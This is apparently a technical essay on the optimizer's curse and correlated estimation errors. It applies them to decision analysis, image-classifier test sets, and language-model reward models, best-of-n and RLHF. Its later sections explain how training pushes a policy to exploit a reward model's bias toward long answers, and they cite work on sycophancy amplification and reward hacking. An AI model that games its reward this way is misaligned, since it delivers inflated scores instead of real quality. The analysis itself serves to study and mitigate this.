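# Correlated errors across options and estimators, and the limits of averaging them out

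## Choosing the highest score, and where the error in a score can lie

The optimizer's curse is a bias that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who advise firms on which project to fund or how to develop an oil field, but the same arithmetic applies to a program that drafts sixteen answers to a question and keeps the one with the best grade. The options are the things to choose between, and the estimator is whatever assigns values to them, such as an analyst's spreadsheet or a trained model.

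Errors in estimates are often correlated, though simple accounts of the curse treat them as independent. An analyst who is too optimistic about the oil price will overvalue every field on the list, which mostly leaves their order unchanged. But three analysts who rely on the same faulty geological survey may all overvalue the same field, which can put the wrong field on top. Adding a fourth analyst who uses the same survey will not help much.

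### Why the winning score is too high

Smith and Winkler start with three options whose true values are all zero. They define the true value as what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while the full analysis would cost millions. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

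The overestimate scales with the size of the errors, so with a standard deviation of $2 million the winner's score would be $1.7 million too high on average. It also grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The exact values in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give 2.04 for thirty. Going from three options to thirty makes the overestimate only about 2.4 times as large.

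None of this depends on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes one line. Write V for a score and μ for a true value, and let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w scored at least as high as b. The right side is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the winner's overestimate on the left averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normal or independent. Correlation between the errors can therefore change the size of the curse or even eliminate it, but it cannot make the winner worth more than its score on average as long as each estimate is unbiased.

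Equal true values are the worst case, because only error separates the options' scores. Smith and Winkler also spaced three options evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the expected overestimate falls to 0.54 and the truly best option scores highest 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best option scores highest 92% of the time. These overestimates come from their 2007 correction. The original paper printed 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does as the options move apart.

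The calculation is reasonably accurate for current software. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. With 16 test questions, the rewrites that won in the first round had a measured gain 9.1 percentage points larger than their gain on 600 separate questions. A statistical model with normal errors, which used a separate pilot to estimate how good rewrites tend to be, implied a gap of 9.0 points. With 256 test questions, the observed gap was 0.1 points and the implied gap was 1.3. The figures match on average, but not always on individual tasks. On one task with 16 questions, the statistical model implied a gap of 7.0 points and the loops produced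 12.9.

### Selection bias and regret

Selection bias and regret are easy to confuse. Selection bias is the expected amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value because the option was chosen by its score. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse concerns selection bias: the decision may be sensible even though the forecast of its value is too optimistic.

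Selection bias or regret can be large while the other is zero. In the case of three equal options, the selection bias is 0.85 and the regret is zero, because there was nothing better to pick. Suppose instead that two options are worth 10 and 6, and an estimator always scores the first at 5 and the second at 6. The second option is chosen and its score is exactly right, so the selection bias is zero, but the regret is 4.

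*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper on picking the best variant from a randomized experiment, connects the two with an identity. Regret equals the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the winner's own true value, minus the amount by which that score exceeds the true value of the best option. A reader's comment under lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, provides an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label with a noisy count. One label is nearly exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, with labels that can be off by about 20 either way, and the highest of those labels reads 60. Whoever takes that box gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than the number on the label. The label exceeds the contents of the best box by only about 10, so the regret is about 5 coins.

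Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy and pulling it toward the value expected beforehand, more strongly when the noise is greater. In the boxes example, this can change the choice because it lowers the unreliable labels and barely changes the reliable one. But if all estimates are equally noisy, with independent errors, and the prior expectation is the same for every option, the correction shrinks them all in the same proportion. This corrects the forecast but leaves the regret unchanged, because the options stay in the same order.

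Which loss matters depends on what happens after the choice. A firm that bases its budget on the winner's estimated profit needs that estimate to be right. A user who reads the answer that a program selected never sees its score, so only regret matters to that user.

### Reward models, best-of-n and ensembles

Much of the recent evidence on correlated errors comes from language models, where automatic scoring has become routine. A reward model scores a language model's outputs. It learns from preference judgements, in which people, or sometimes another model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians,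 gives the standard assumption behind this training. The probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is σ(R(y) − R(z)), where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, a reward model that added 5 points to every answer would fit the preference data just as well.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n candidate answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the choice among options described above, with answers as the options and the reward model as the estimator. The other main use is training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the language model that writes the answers, in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Training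 doesn't pick from a list of options, but it creates a similar pressure toward overestimated answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy can also move toward kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the preference data, so the reward model's earlier accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this pressure. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized against those. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

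The obvious defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several estimators, most simply by averaging them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) typically used five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Panels of language-model judges work on the same principle, pooling the verdicts of several general-purpose models instructed to grade or compare answers.

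### A table of scores

To see what an ensemble can and cannot fix, it helps to picture the scores as a table with one row for each option and one column for each estimator. The score that estimator j gives to option i is

V_ij = μ_i + a + c_i + u_ij.

Here μ_i is the true value of option i. The constant error a is the same in every cell, the shared error c_i is the same for every estimator in row i, and the private error u_ij is specific to one cell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits the scores of reward models and judges in nearly the same way, but also allows each estimator its own offset, since some tend to give higher scores than others. Averaging merges those offsets into a single number that is the same for every option and so behaves just like a.

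Suppose the options are three answers to a question and the estimators are three reward models. Answer A is the best. Answer C is the worst, but all three reward models overrate it because it is long and sounds confident. The private error is in brackets after each score.

| Answer | True value μ_i | Constant error a | Shared error c_i | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 | Estimator 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
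| A | 10 | +2 | −1 | 13 (+2) | 10 (−1) | 10 (−1) | 11 |
| B | 8 | +2 | −2 | 7 (−1) | 12 (+4) | 5 (−3) | 8 |
| C | 7 | +2 | +3 | 10 (−2) | 11 (−1) | 15 (+3) | 12 |

Each estimator gives a different option the highest score. Estimator 1 correctly ranks A first, though partly by luck, because its private errors happen to favour A. Estimator 2 ranks B first, for a regret of 2. Estimator 3 ranks C first, with a score of 15 against a true value of 7. The private errors in each row add up to zero in this example, so averaging removes them completely; with real estimators it would only shrink them. The average score still ranks C first, with an overestimate of 5 and a regret of 3.

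Subtracting the constant error, a, from every score leaves averages of 9, 6 and 10, so C still has the highest. The constant error affects the forecast but not the ranking, since it is the same for every option. Averaging over estimators does not remove it, because they all share it. The three average scores exceed the true values by 1, 0 and 5, so an answer picked at random would be overestimated by 2 on average, which is the value of a. C is overestimated by 3 points more than that because it was chosen for its high score.

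If we remove the shared error instead, the averages become 12, 10 and 9, so A wins and the regret is zero. Averaging helps here because, on their own, estimator 2 would still have wrongly chosen B and estimator 3 would still have wrongly chosen C. Private errors disturb a single estimator's ranking but shrink in the average as the number of estimators grows.

The shared error differs from row to row, so it can change the order of the options, and it is the same along each row, so averaging does not reduce it. Averaging a hundred more reward models with the same bias toward long, confident answers would give 11, 8 and 12 again, apart from whatever remained of their private errors.

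The constant error occurs in practice. Reward models have it because preference data cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and Gao and colleagues had to recentre theirs so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare them. In Hu and Tang's loops, it arises because all four rewrites are compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction scored well by luck, the measured gains of all four are too low by the same amount.

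### Two kinds of correlation

Errors in the table can be correlated in two directions. Correlation across options, written ρ, applies within a column and is positive if an estimator that overrates one answer tends to overrate the competing answers too. Correlation between estimators, written r, applies within a row and is positive if, when one estimator overrates an answer, the others tend to overrate that same answer.

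Neither r nor ρ determines the other. With only one analyst, r is undefined, but an overly optimistic oil price assumption can still push ρ close to 1. Three identical copies of a reward model have an r of 1 even if their errors on different answers are unrelated. Smith and Winkler noted that errors common to all options tend to reduce selection bias. Errors common to all estimators limit how much averaging can reduce error.

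Pooling errors over many prompts can blur the distinction. If some prompts lead every reward model to score all answers too high, a is large on those prompts and small on others, and the pooled errors will look correlated between estimators even though no ranking has changed. Afrin and Shihab keep the offsets of each prompt separate for this reason. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids the problem, because a cancels. On such pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading language-model judges from different companies. That figure estimates r and does not constrain ρ.

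## Errors common to all options: when correlation makes selection bias smaller

The estimates in a single study often depend on the same inputs. Estimates for different research strategies may all use one guess at the chance of technical success, and those for different oil field plans may all use one figure for the oil in the ground. If that input is too optimistic, the estimates all tend to be too high, so the correlation across options, ρ, is positive. Smith and Winkler expected this to be the usual case. Ben-Haim's lecture notes reproduce their small example of its effect.

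Suppose two options have the same true value, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d, and the option with the higher estimate is chosen. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high by d 75% of the time and too low by d 25% of the time, so the selection bias is 0.75d − 0.25d, or half of d. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the bias is d. In general, if the errors have correlation ρ, the bias is d(1−ρ)/2.

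### Why the common part drops out

With normal errors, the calculation extends to any number of options. Suppose one estimator scores n options, and write its error on option i as

e_i = σ(√ρ·z + √(1−ρ)·w_i).

Here z and the w_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every error includes the same z, but each option has its own w_i. The square roots keep the variance of e_i at σ²ρ + σ²(1−ρ) = σ² for any ρ, and make the correlation between the errors on any two options equal to ρ. In the notation of the score table, σ√ρ·z is the constant error a, and the rest of e_i is c_i + u_ij, two terms we can't separate with only one estimator.

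Let every option have the same true value μ. Option i then scores μ + σ√ρ·z + σ√(1−ρ)·w_i. The first two terms are the same for all options, so the highest score goes to the option with the largest w_i, and z has no influence on which one that is. The winner's score exceeds its true value by

σ√ρ·z + σ√(1−ρ)·max(w_i).

The first term averages zero. The second averages σ√(1−ρ)·m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, such as 0.85 for three options and 2.04 for thirty. So

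selection bias = σ√(1−ρ)·m_n.

Because of the square root, a moderate correlation reduces the bias only modestly. At ρ = 0.5 the bias is 29% smaller than with independent errors. At 0.75 it is half as large, and removing 90% of it takes a correlation of 0.99. Thirty options with a correlation of 0.75 have a bias of 1.02σ, about the same as four options with independent errors.

Negative correlation makes the bias larger, by the same formula, but the increase can be large only when there are few options. Two errors can have a correlation of −1, which raises the bias by 41%. Thirty errors cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/29, and a correlation of −1/29 raises the bias by less than 2%.

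### Options that differ in true value

When all options are worth the same, it doesn't matter which one wins. Suppose instead that the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_μ. Write s² = σ²(1−ρ) for the variance of the error that remains once the common part has dropped out. The scores now differ for two reasons, true value and remaining error, and the top score stands √(σ_μ² + s²)·m_n above the average on the list. With normal distributions, each source accounts for a share of that lead in proportion to its variance:

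selection bias = s²/√(σ_μ² + s²)·m_n

true value gained = σ_μ²/√(σ_μ² + s²)·m_n.

The true value gained is how much more the chosen option is worth, on average, than one picked at random. For thirty options with σ_μ = σ = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Correlation ρ | Selection bias | True value gained | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
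| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.04 | 0 |

Here, a correlation of 0.75 cuts the bias by more than two thirds, compared with half when the options were equal. The remaining errors are smaller, and they also less often determine which option wins, because they have to outweigh real differences in value. The choice improves for the same reason.

Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three evenly spaced options assume independent errors, but they can be converted to show the same effect. A correlation of 0.75 halves the errors that affect the ranking, so options one standard deviation apart behave as if they were two apart. The bias at ρ = 0.75 is therefore half the corrected figure at twice the spacing. The last two columns below use this conversion.

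| Spacing of true values | Bias as first printed | Corrected bias | Best option wins | Bias at ρ = 0.75 | Best option wins at ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.42 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% | 0.23 | 78% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.11 | 92% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.04 | 98% |

At a spacing of 1.0 the bias falls to about a fifth.

The direction of the effect does not depend on normal errors or on any particular spacing of the true values. Suppose the true values are fixed and the remaining errors are s·w_i, with each w_i averaging zero, and let F(s) be the average top score. For any one draw of the w_i, each option's score is a straight line in s, so the top score is a convex curve, meaning it never bends downward. F is an average of these curves, so it is also convex. Its slope is the average w_i of the winning option, and the selection bias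 is s times that slope. The slope is never negative and never falls as s grows, so a smaller s cannot raise the bias. A smaller s also cannot lower the average true value of the chosen option. That value is F(s) minus the bias, which is the height at which the tangent to F at s meets the vertical axis. Because F is convex, this height never rises as s grows.

### Correlated true values have the opposite effect

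Options that share inputs often have similar true values too. For example, a rich oil field raises the value of every plan to develop it. Smith and Winkler found that positive correlation between the true values increases disappointment, while positive correlation between the estimates reduces it.

The formula for normal errors explains why. If the true values have a correlation κ, the part they have in common lifts all options equally and does nothing to separate them. Only σ_μ²(1−κ) of their variance helps the best option stand out, so the selection bias becomes

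σ²(1−ρ)/√(σ_μ²(1−κ) + σ²(1−ρ))·m_n.

A larger κ shrinks the denominator and so increases the bias. For the same thirty options with independent errors, raising κ from 0 to 0.75 increases the bias from 1.44 to 1.83 and reduces the true value gained from 1.44 to 0.46. Raising ρ to 0.75 instead, with κ at 0, swaps these results, giving a bias of 0.46 and a gain of 1.83. If κ and ρ are both 0.75, the bias and the gain are each 0.72, half their values with no correlation.

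An analyst therefore can't infer much about the size of the bias from a high correlation between the scores in old studies. The scores may have moved together because their errors did, which makes the bias smaller, or because the options really were similar, which makes it larger. The analyst needs some realized outcomes to tell which explanation is right.

The two effects are easy to confuse. *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, a set of slides by Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck, cites Smith and Winkler for the claim that positively correlated errors aggravate the curse. The passage in Ben-Haim's notes states the reverse. The claim in the slides may have been about correlated true values, or about risk. A funder who picks twenty projects out of a hundred can count on independent errors partly offsetting one another, but not on an error common to all twenty doing so. The common error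 makes the total result less predictable, but it doesn't increase the average disappointment.

### The total amount of error has to stay fixed

All these results compare cases with the same total error variance, σ², so as ρ rises, common error replaces error that would have differed between options. That comparison is reasonable for two estimation methods that are equally accurate on a single option, but wrong for someone who adds a new source of common error to an existing set of estimates.

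Suppose the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst then adds an uncertain oil price that shifts every estimate by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1.73. The total standard deviation rises to 2 and the correlation to 0.75. The formula gives a selection bias of 2 × 0.5 × m_n, the same as before, because the shared shift makes the forecasts less accurate without changing their ranking. A high ρ alone therefore doesn't mean that the selection bias is small. The useful quantity is σ²(1−ρ), which is half the variance of the difference between the errors on two options.

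The correlation also affects how far to pull scores toward the average, the correction Smith and Winkler recommend. In the example with thirty options and ρ = 0.75, the winner scores 2.28 above the average but its true value is 1.83 above it, so the right correction keeps 80% of the lead. An analyst who knows the total error variance but assumes independence would keep only 50%, putting the lead at 1.14. That undervalues the chosen option by about 0.7, more than the 0.46 by which the uncorrected score overvalues it.

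The derivation also assumes that the common error is equally large for every option. Smith and Winkler's examples satisfy this only roughly. An error in the probability of success has a bigger effect on a strategy with a bigger payoff, and an error that varies with a feature of the options can change their ranking. A similar problem arises when options share errors only within groups. If thirty plans of equal value are split evenly among three oil fields, and errors have a correlation of 0.75 within a field but none between fields, the bias is about 1.5σ. It would be 1.02σ if the 0.75 correlation held across all thirty plans, and 2.04σ if the errors were independent.

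### A smaller bias with a less predictable error

Correlation reduces selection bias, which is an average, but the common error z remains in the winner's score. With thirty equally good options and independent errors, the winner's score is almost certain to be too high, by 2.04σ on average with a standard deviation of about 0.5σ. At ρ = 0.75 the average falls to 1.02σ, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.9σ, and the score is too low about one time in eight. A firm that chooses once gets a single draw of z, so knowing that z averages zero over many studies won't help it much when it sets this year's budget.

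Sometimes the average of z is not zero either. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, distinguish selection bias from a systematic bias in all the estimates, which may come from overoptimism or from deliberate misrepresentation by the people proposing the projects. In the notation used here, systematic bias means that the constant error a has a positive average. This bias adds to the disappointment whichever option wins, and a higher correlation does not reduce it.

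### Comparing the winner with doing nothing

Even a constant error can lead to a bad decision if one of the alternatives does not share it. Suppose a firm can drill one of three oil fields or none. The fields are truly worth −1, −2 and −3 million dollars, and an oil price forecast that is too high adds 4 million to each estimate. The estimates are 3, 2 and 1 million. The firm correctly identifies the best field, drills it, and loses a million dollars it would have kept by drilling none. If the forecast were too low instead, the firm could reject three profitable fields.

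The outside alternative breaks the assumption of equal correlation, because its value is known and its error is always zero. Selection bias therefore no longer vanishes as ρ approaches 1. Suppose all the options are truly worth zero and have identical errors. If the firm drills only when the estimates are positive, it acts only on overestimates. If each decision to stay out counts as zero surprise, the bias is 0.40σ, regardless of the number of fields. The outside alternative makes less difference at ρ = 0.75 with thirty options, where it raises the bias from 1.02σ to about 1.08σ.

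Estimating the values of both options in the same study helps remove shared errors from the comparison. Smith and Winkler discuss the "value added" by an analysis, which is the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the default the firm would otherwise have followed. If both estimates use the same oil price and both plans depend on it equally, an error in that price cancels in the subtraction. The error remains if the default's value comes from another source, such as last year's accounts.

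The drawback of this method is that the default's own error affects every comparison. In Hu and Tang's loops, for example, a lucky score for the current instruction may lead the loop to reject all four rewrites, even if one is a real improvement.

Best-of-n has the same problem when a program must decide whether the best answer is good enough to show the user. Preference data don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so the model can rank sixteen answers well while its top score is little help in making that decision.

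A firm can sometimes estimate the constant error from historical records. If it knows what projects of this kind are worth on average, it can subtract that figure from the average score on the current list, and the difference is its estimate. In the example with thirty options and ρ = 0.75, the constant error has a standard deviation of 0.87, and this method estimates it to within about 0.2. The method assumes that the current projects are typical. If they are all unusually good, the firm will mistake their quality for optimism in the scores.

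### Bidders who make the same mistake

A similar calculation applies to an auction in which several bidders each estimate the value of a single item. The highest bidder tends to have overvalued the item, an effect known as the winner's curse. In *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates*, Winkler and Brooks (1980) modelled bidders whose errors may depend on one another, studied how this affects the winner's curse, and worked out optimal bidding strategies.

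The equal-correlation formula suggests the direction of the effect in the simple case where an item is worth the same to every bidder and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. An error common to all bidders doesn't affect who wins, so the highest estimate is too high by σ√(1−r)·m_n on average, where r is the correlation between estimators. With ten bidders and a σ of $10 million, that is $15.4 million if the errors are independent and $7.7 million if r is 0.75. When errors are correlated, winning is therefore weaker evidence that a bidder's own estimate was too high, and the bidder needs a smaller correction for it. This correction doesn't remove the common error, though. If every bidder trusts the same survey and it overstates the item's value, the winner overpays and can't detect the mistake by looking at rival bids, because they are too high as well.

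A higher correlation r reduces the selection bias here because the auction selects the highest estimate. Averaging the ten estimates instead would become less useful as r increased.

### Why a reused test set can stay useful

The best evidence that common errors reduce selection bias in practice comes from image classification. Researchers compare classifiers, which are programs that label images, by their accuracy on a fixed test set that they reuse for years. The classifiers are the options, and the test set is the estimator. A classifier's true value is its accuracy on all images of the relevant kind, and the error comes from which images happened to be in the test set. The classifier with the highest test accuracy should therefore tend to look better than it is.

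Reusing a test set could make this much worse. For k models chosen in advance and N test images, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / N), which grows very slowly with k. But researchers design new models after seeing how the old ones scored, and in the worst case that raises the error to about √(k/N). In practice, the increase seems to have been small. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by carefully following the original procedures. Accuracy generally fell, but newer models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. An error that was the same for every model would produce that pattern, but so would slightly harder images in the new sets.

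Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proposed that similarity between models is part of the explanation. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to much more accurate later designs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on 62%.

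These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of two models. If all 66 had the same true accuracy, the formula would give a selection bias of about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for independent errors. The reduction is small because simply choosing among 66 models on a test set of 50,000 images produces little bias even when errors are independent. Similarity between models matters more when researchers try thousands of models or when the test set is small.

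Mania and colleagues measured the benefit by the number of models that researchers can safely test. The standard calculation adds up each model's separate chance of a misleading score. For models with 75.6% accuracy, it guarantees that researchers can test 257,397 of them on the ImageNet test set with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Adding up the chances overstates the risk when the models are similar, because a test set that gives one model an accurate score will probably do the same for a model that makes nearly the same mistakes. Accounting for the observed similarity raised the guaranteed number about fourfold.

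A stronger assumption gave a figure of 100 million models. It divides the images into easy ones, which every model gets right, and hard ones, on which the models make independent mistakes. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, which fits the assumption, but all 66 were wrong on 4.7%, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. Mania and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, since the models agree more than they would under this assumption.

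They also examined models from an automatic search guided by its earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen designs from this search had an average accuracy of 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and matched on 97.5% of images. The twenty highest-scoring designs matched on 97.6%. The guaranteed number of testable models rose by a factor of 9.9 for the random group and 12.0 for the top group. Models this accurate would match on about 94% of images even if their mistakes were independent, which explains much of the difference from the 85% match rate on ImageNet. The correlation between their errors is again about 0.6.

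Similarity is probably only part of the reason old test sets have held up. Mania and colleagues mention other work showing that overfitting is slower when researchers only check whether a new model beats the previous best, and when a task has many possible labels. Similarity also leaves room for real progress, since two models that match on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

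## Errors that follow a feature of the options: when a bias grows with optimization

An error cancels out when options are compared only if it is equally large for every option, and many errors with a single cause differ in size from one option to another. An oil price forecast that is $10 a barrel too high adds $10 million to the estimated value of a field with one million barrels and $50 million to that of a field with five million. The same mistake therefore favours the larger field by $40 million.

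In general, suppose a value model gives too much weight to some feature of the options, such as the number of barrels in a field or the number of words in an answer. Let x_i be the amount of the feature in option i, measured from the average of the options on offer, and let β be the excess weight. The score is then

V_i = μ_i + a + βx_i + ε_i,

where βx_i is a feature-driven error and ε_i is whatever other error the option has. In the score table, βx_i belongs to c_i if every estimator has the same excess weight, and to u_ij if only one estimator has it.

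Options with similar x have similar errors. The error that the feature causes cancels between two 500-word answers, but it leaves a difference of 300β between a 500-word answer and a 200-word one. Suppose β is unknown in advance and has mean zero. The covariance between the errors that the feature causes on options i and j is then Var(β)·x_i·x_j, which is positive for two long answers and negative for a long one and a short one. Because the x_i add up to zero, the average covariance over all pairs is slightly negative, so this correlation gives none of the protection that an equal correlation across the whole list would.

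### One choice from a fixed pool

Suppose that true value, the feature and the remaining error all vary normally and independently, with standard deviations σ_μ, σ_x and s. The standard deviation of the scores is then

σ_S = √(σ_μ² + β²σ_x² + s²),

and the top score in a best-of-n choice is σ_S·m_n above the average. As before, each source supplies a share of that lead in proportion to its variance. The feature's share is β²σ_x²/σ_S², so on average

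feature-driven error at the winner = β²σ_x²/σ_S·m_n.

Independent noise with variance β²σ_x² would add the same amount. In one choice from a fixed pool, the two kinds of error cause the same selection bias and regret.

The formula can also be written using the correlation between the feature and the score, βσ_x/σ_S, which researchers often report. The feature's share of the winner's lead is the square of that correlation. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, it accounts for 9% of the lead, and the winner is longer than average by 0.3·σ_x·m_n.

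All this assumes that the feature is unrelated to true value. If better answers also tend to be longer, selecting for quality also selects for length, and the excess weight on length applies to those extra words too. The error at the winner becomes β(βσ_x² + Cov(μ,x))/σ_S·m_n, and σ_S is also larger.

### Many choices with the same error

Averaging a reward model's scores over many prompts reduces patternless noise but not a bias that follows a feature of the answers. Suppose a developer compares two styles of answer by their average scores on 1,000 prompts, and the second style is 100 words longer but no better. If the reward model adds half a point per 100 words, the second style will score half a point higher, however many prompts the developer uses. Patternless noise with a standard deviation of half a point in each score would shift the difference between the averages by only about 0.02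 points.

Noise still inflates the winning score in each best-of-n choice, however many times the choice is repeated, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of option. A firm that picks twenty projects using noisy estimates gets a mix of projects, but if the estimates all assume too high an oil price, it gets twenty projects that depend on oil.

### What a policy can learn from its scores

Training makes the difference larger. Reinforcement learning updates parameters that affect many answers, so a high score for one answer also makes similar answers more likely. The policy learns to write long answers if they keep scoring well, but it has nothing general to learn from an answer that scored well by luck, because similar answers probably won't score well.

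Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how far any feature moves. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a strong penalty, and so only weak optimization, the average of a feature changes by approximately

Cov(x, V)/λ,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. For best-of-n the change is exactly n·Cov(x, U^(n−1)), where U is the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. In the model above, the covariance between length and score is βσ_x². Patternless noise has no covariance with length, tone or any other describable feature, so it moves none of them.

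This argument has a limit, because the difference between learnable and patternless error is partly one of degree. The formula for an ideally trained policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on that answer's score, including any random error in the score. A policy that could adjust every answer separately would therefore exploit noise too, provided that the reward model always gave the same answer the same score. Real policies can produce far too many answers to adjust each one separately, and training samples most of them at most once. But a policy trained for a long time on a small set of prompts might memorize some answers that scored too high by chance.

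### The cost of moving a feature

Developers usually measure drift from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the answers. The KL is zero if the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

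Suppose answer lengths are normally distributed, and training raises their mean by δ without changing anything else. For an answer whose length is x above the old mean, the logarithm is (2xδ − δ²)/2σ_x². Under the new policy x averages δ, so

KL = δ²/2σ_x².

Lengthening every answer by one standard deviation costs only half a nat. The average error, meanwhile, grows by βδ.

A policy that gains βδ in score and pays λ per nat does best at

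δ = βσ_x²/λ,

which is the shift that the covariance formula gives. The added error is β²σ_x²/λ, so halving the penalty doubles the error. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, derive the same shift for normally distributed features and a reward that is linear in them. No ceiling appears in the formula. A real feature has one, such as a maximum answer length, but it may lie far outside the range of the starting policy's answers.

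The amount of optimization needed to shift a feature depends on how much the feature varies at the start. If all answers have nearly the same length, σ_x is small and adding a given number of words takes more optimization. Shapira and colleagues find a similar effect for features that are either present or absent. If a policy almost never agrees with a user's false claim, training has little agreement to amplify.

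### An example with answer length

Suppose a policy writes answers that average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100 words, and their true quality has a standard deviation of one point. The reward model overweights length by half a point per 100 words and adds patternless noise with a standard deviation of half a point. The two errors have the same variance, and the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, σ_S, is 1.22 points.

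The table compares best-of-n with a policy trained to the optimum of the formula above. It assumes that training cannot learn the noise.

| Method | Average length in words | Average error from length | Average error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 16 | 372 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best of 1,000 | 432 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 points per nat | 400 | 0.50 | 0 |
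| Trained, penalty of 0.1 points per nat | 800 | 2.50 | 0 |

Best-of-n can only choose among the answers the starting policy writes. The longest of 16 averages about 477 words, and the highest-scoring one is usually shorter because quality and noise also affect the score. Training shifts the whole distribution, so an 800-word answer, five standard deviations above the old average, becomes typical.

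That shift requires a KL divergence of 12.5 nats. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers. Best-of-n would need about 730,000 candidates per prompt to reach 12.5 nats, and even then it would add only about 200 words, because most of its KL would come from selecting on quality and noise.

Training should also raise quality. If quality were as easy to change as length, the formula would give a gain in true value four times as large as the length error. However, a policy that can pad any answer may still be unable to solve some problems, so once the easy improvements in quality run out, further optimization mainly makes answers longer.

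The linear error alone explains a growing gap between score and true value, but not a fall in true value. True value falls only if extra length eventually makes answers worse or crowds out something useful. Gao and colleagues measured such falls in their study of overoptimization. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, saw a similar collapse when they trained a policy against a single reward model, but their experiment does not identify which features caused it.

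### Why past accuracy gives little warning

In the example, length errors on the original answers have a standard deviation of half a point, so they would lower accuracy only modestly in a test. After training against the weaker penalty, they average 2.5 points. The reward model is unchanged, but the answers have moved to a range where the same excess weight on length causes larger errors.

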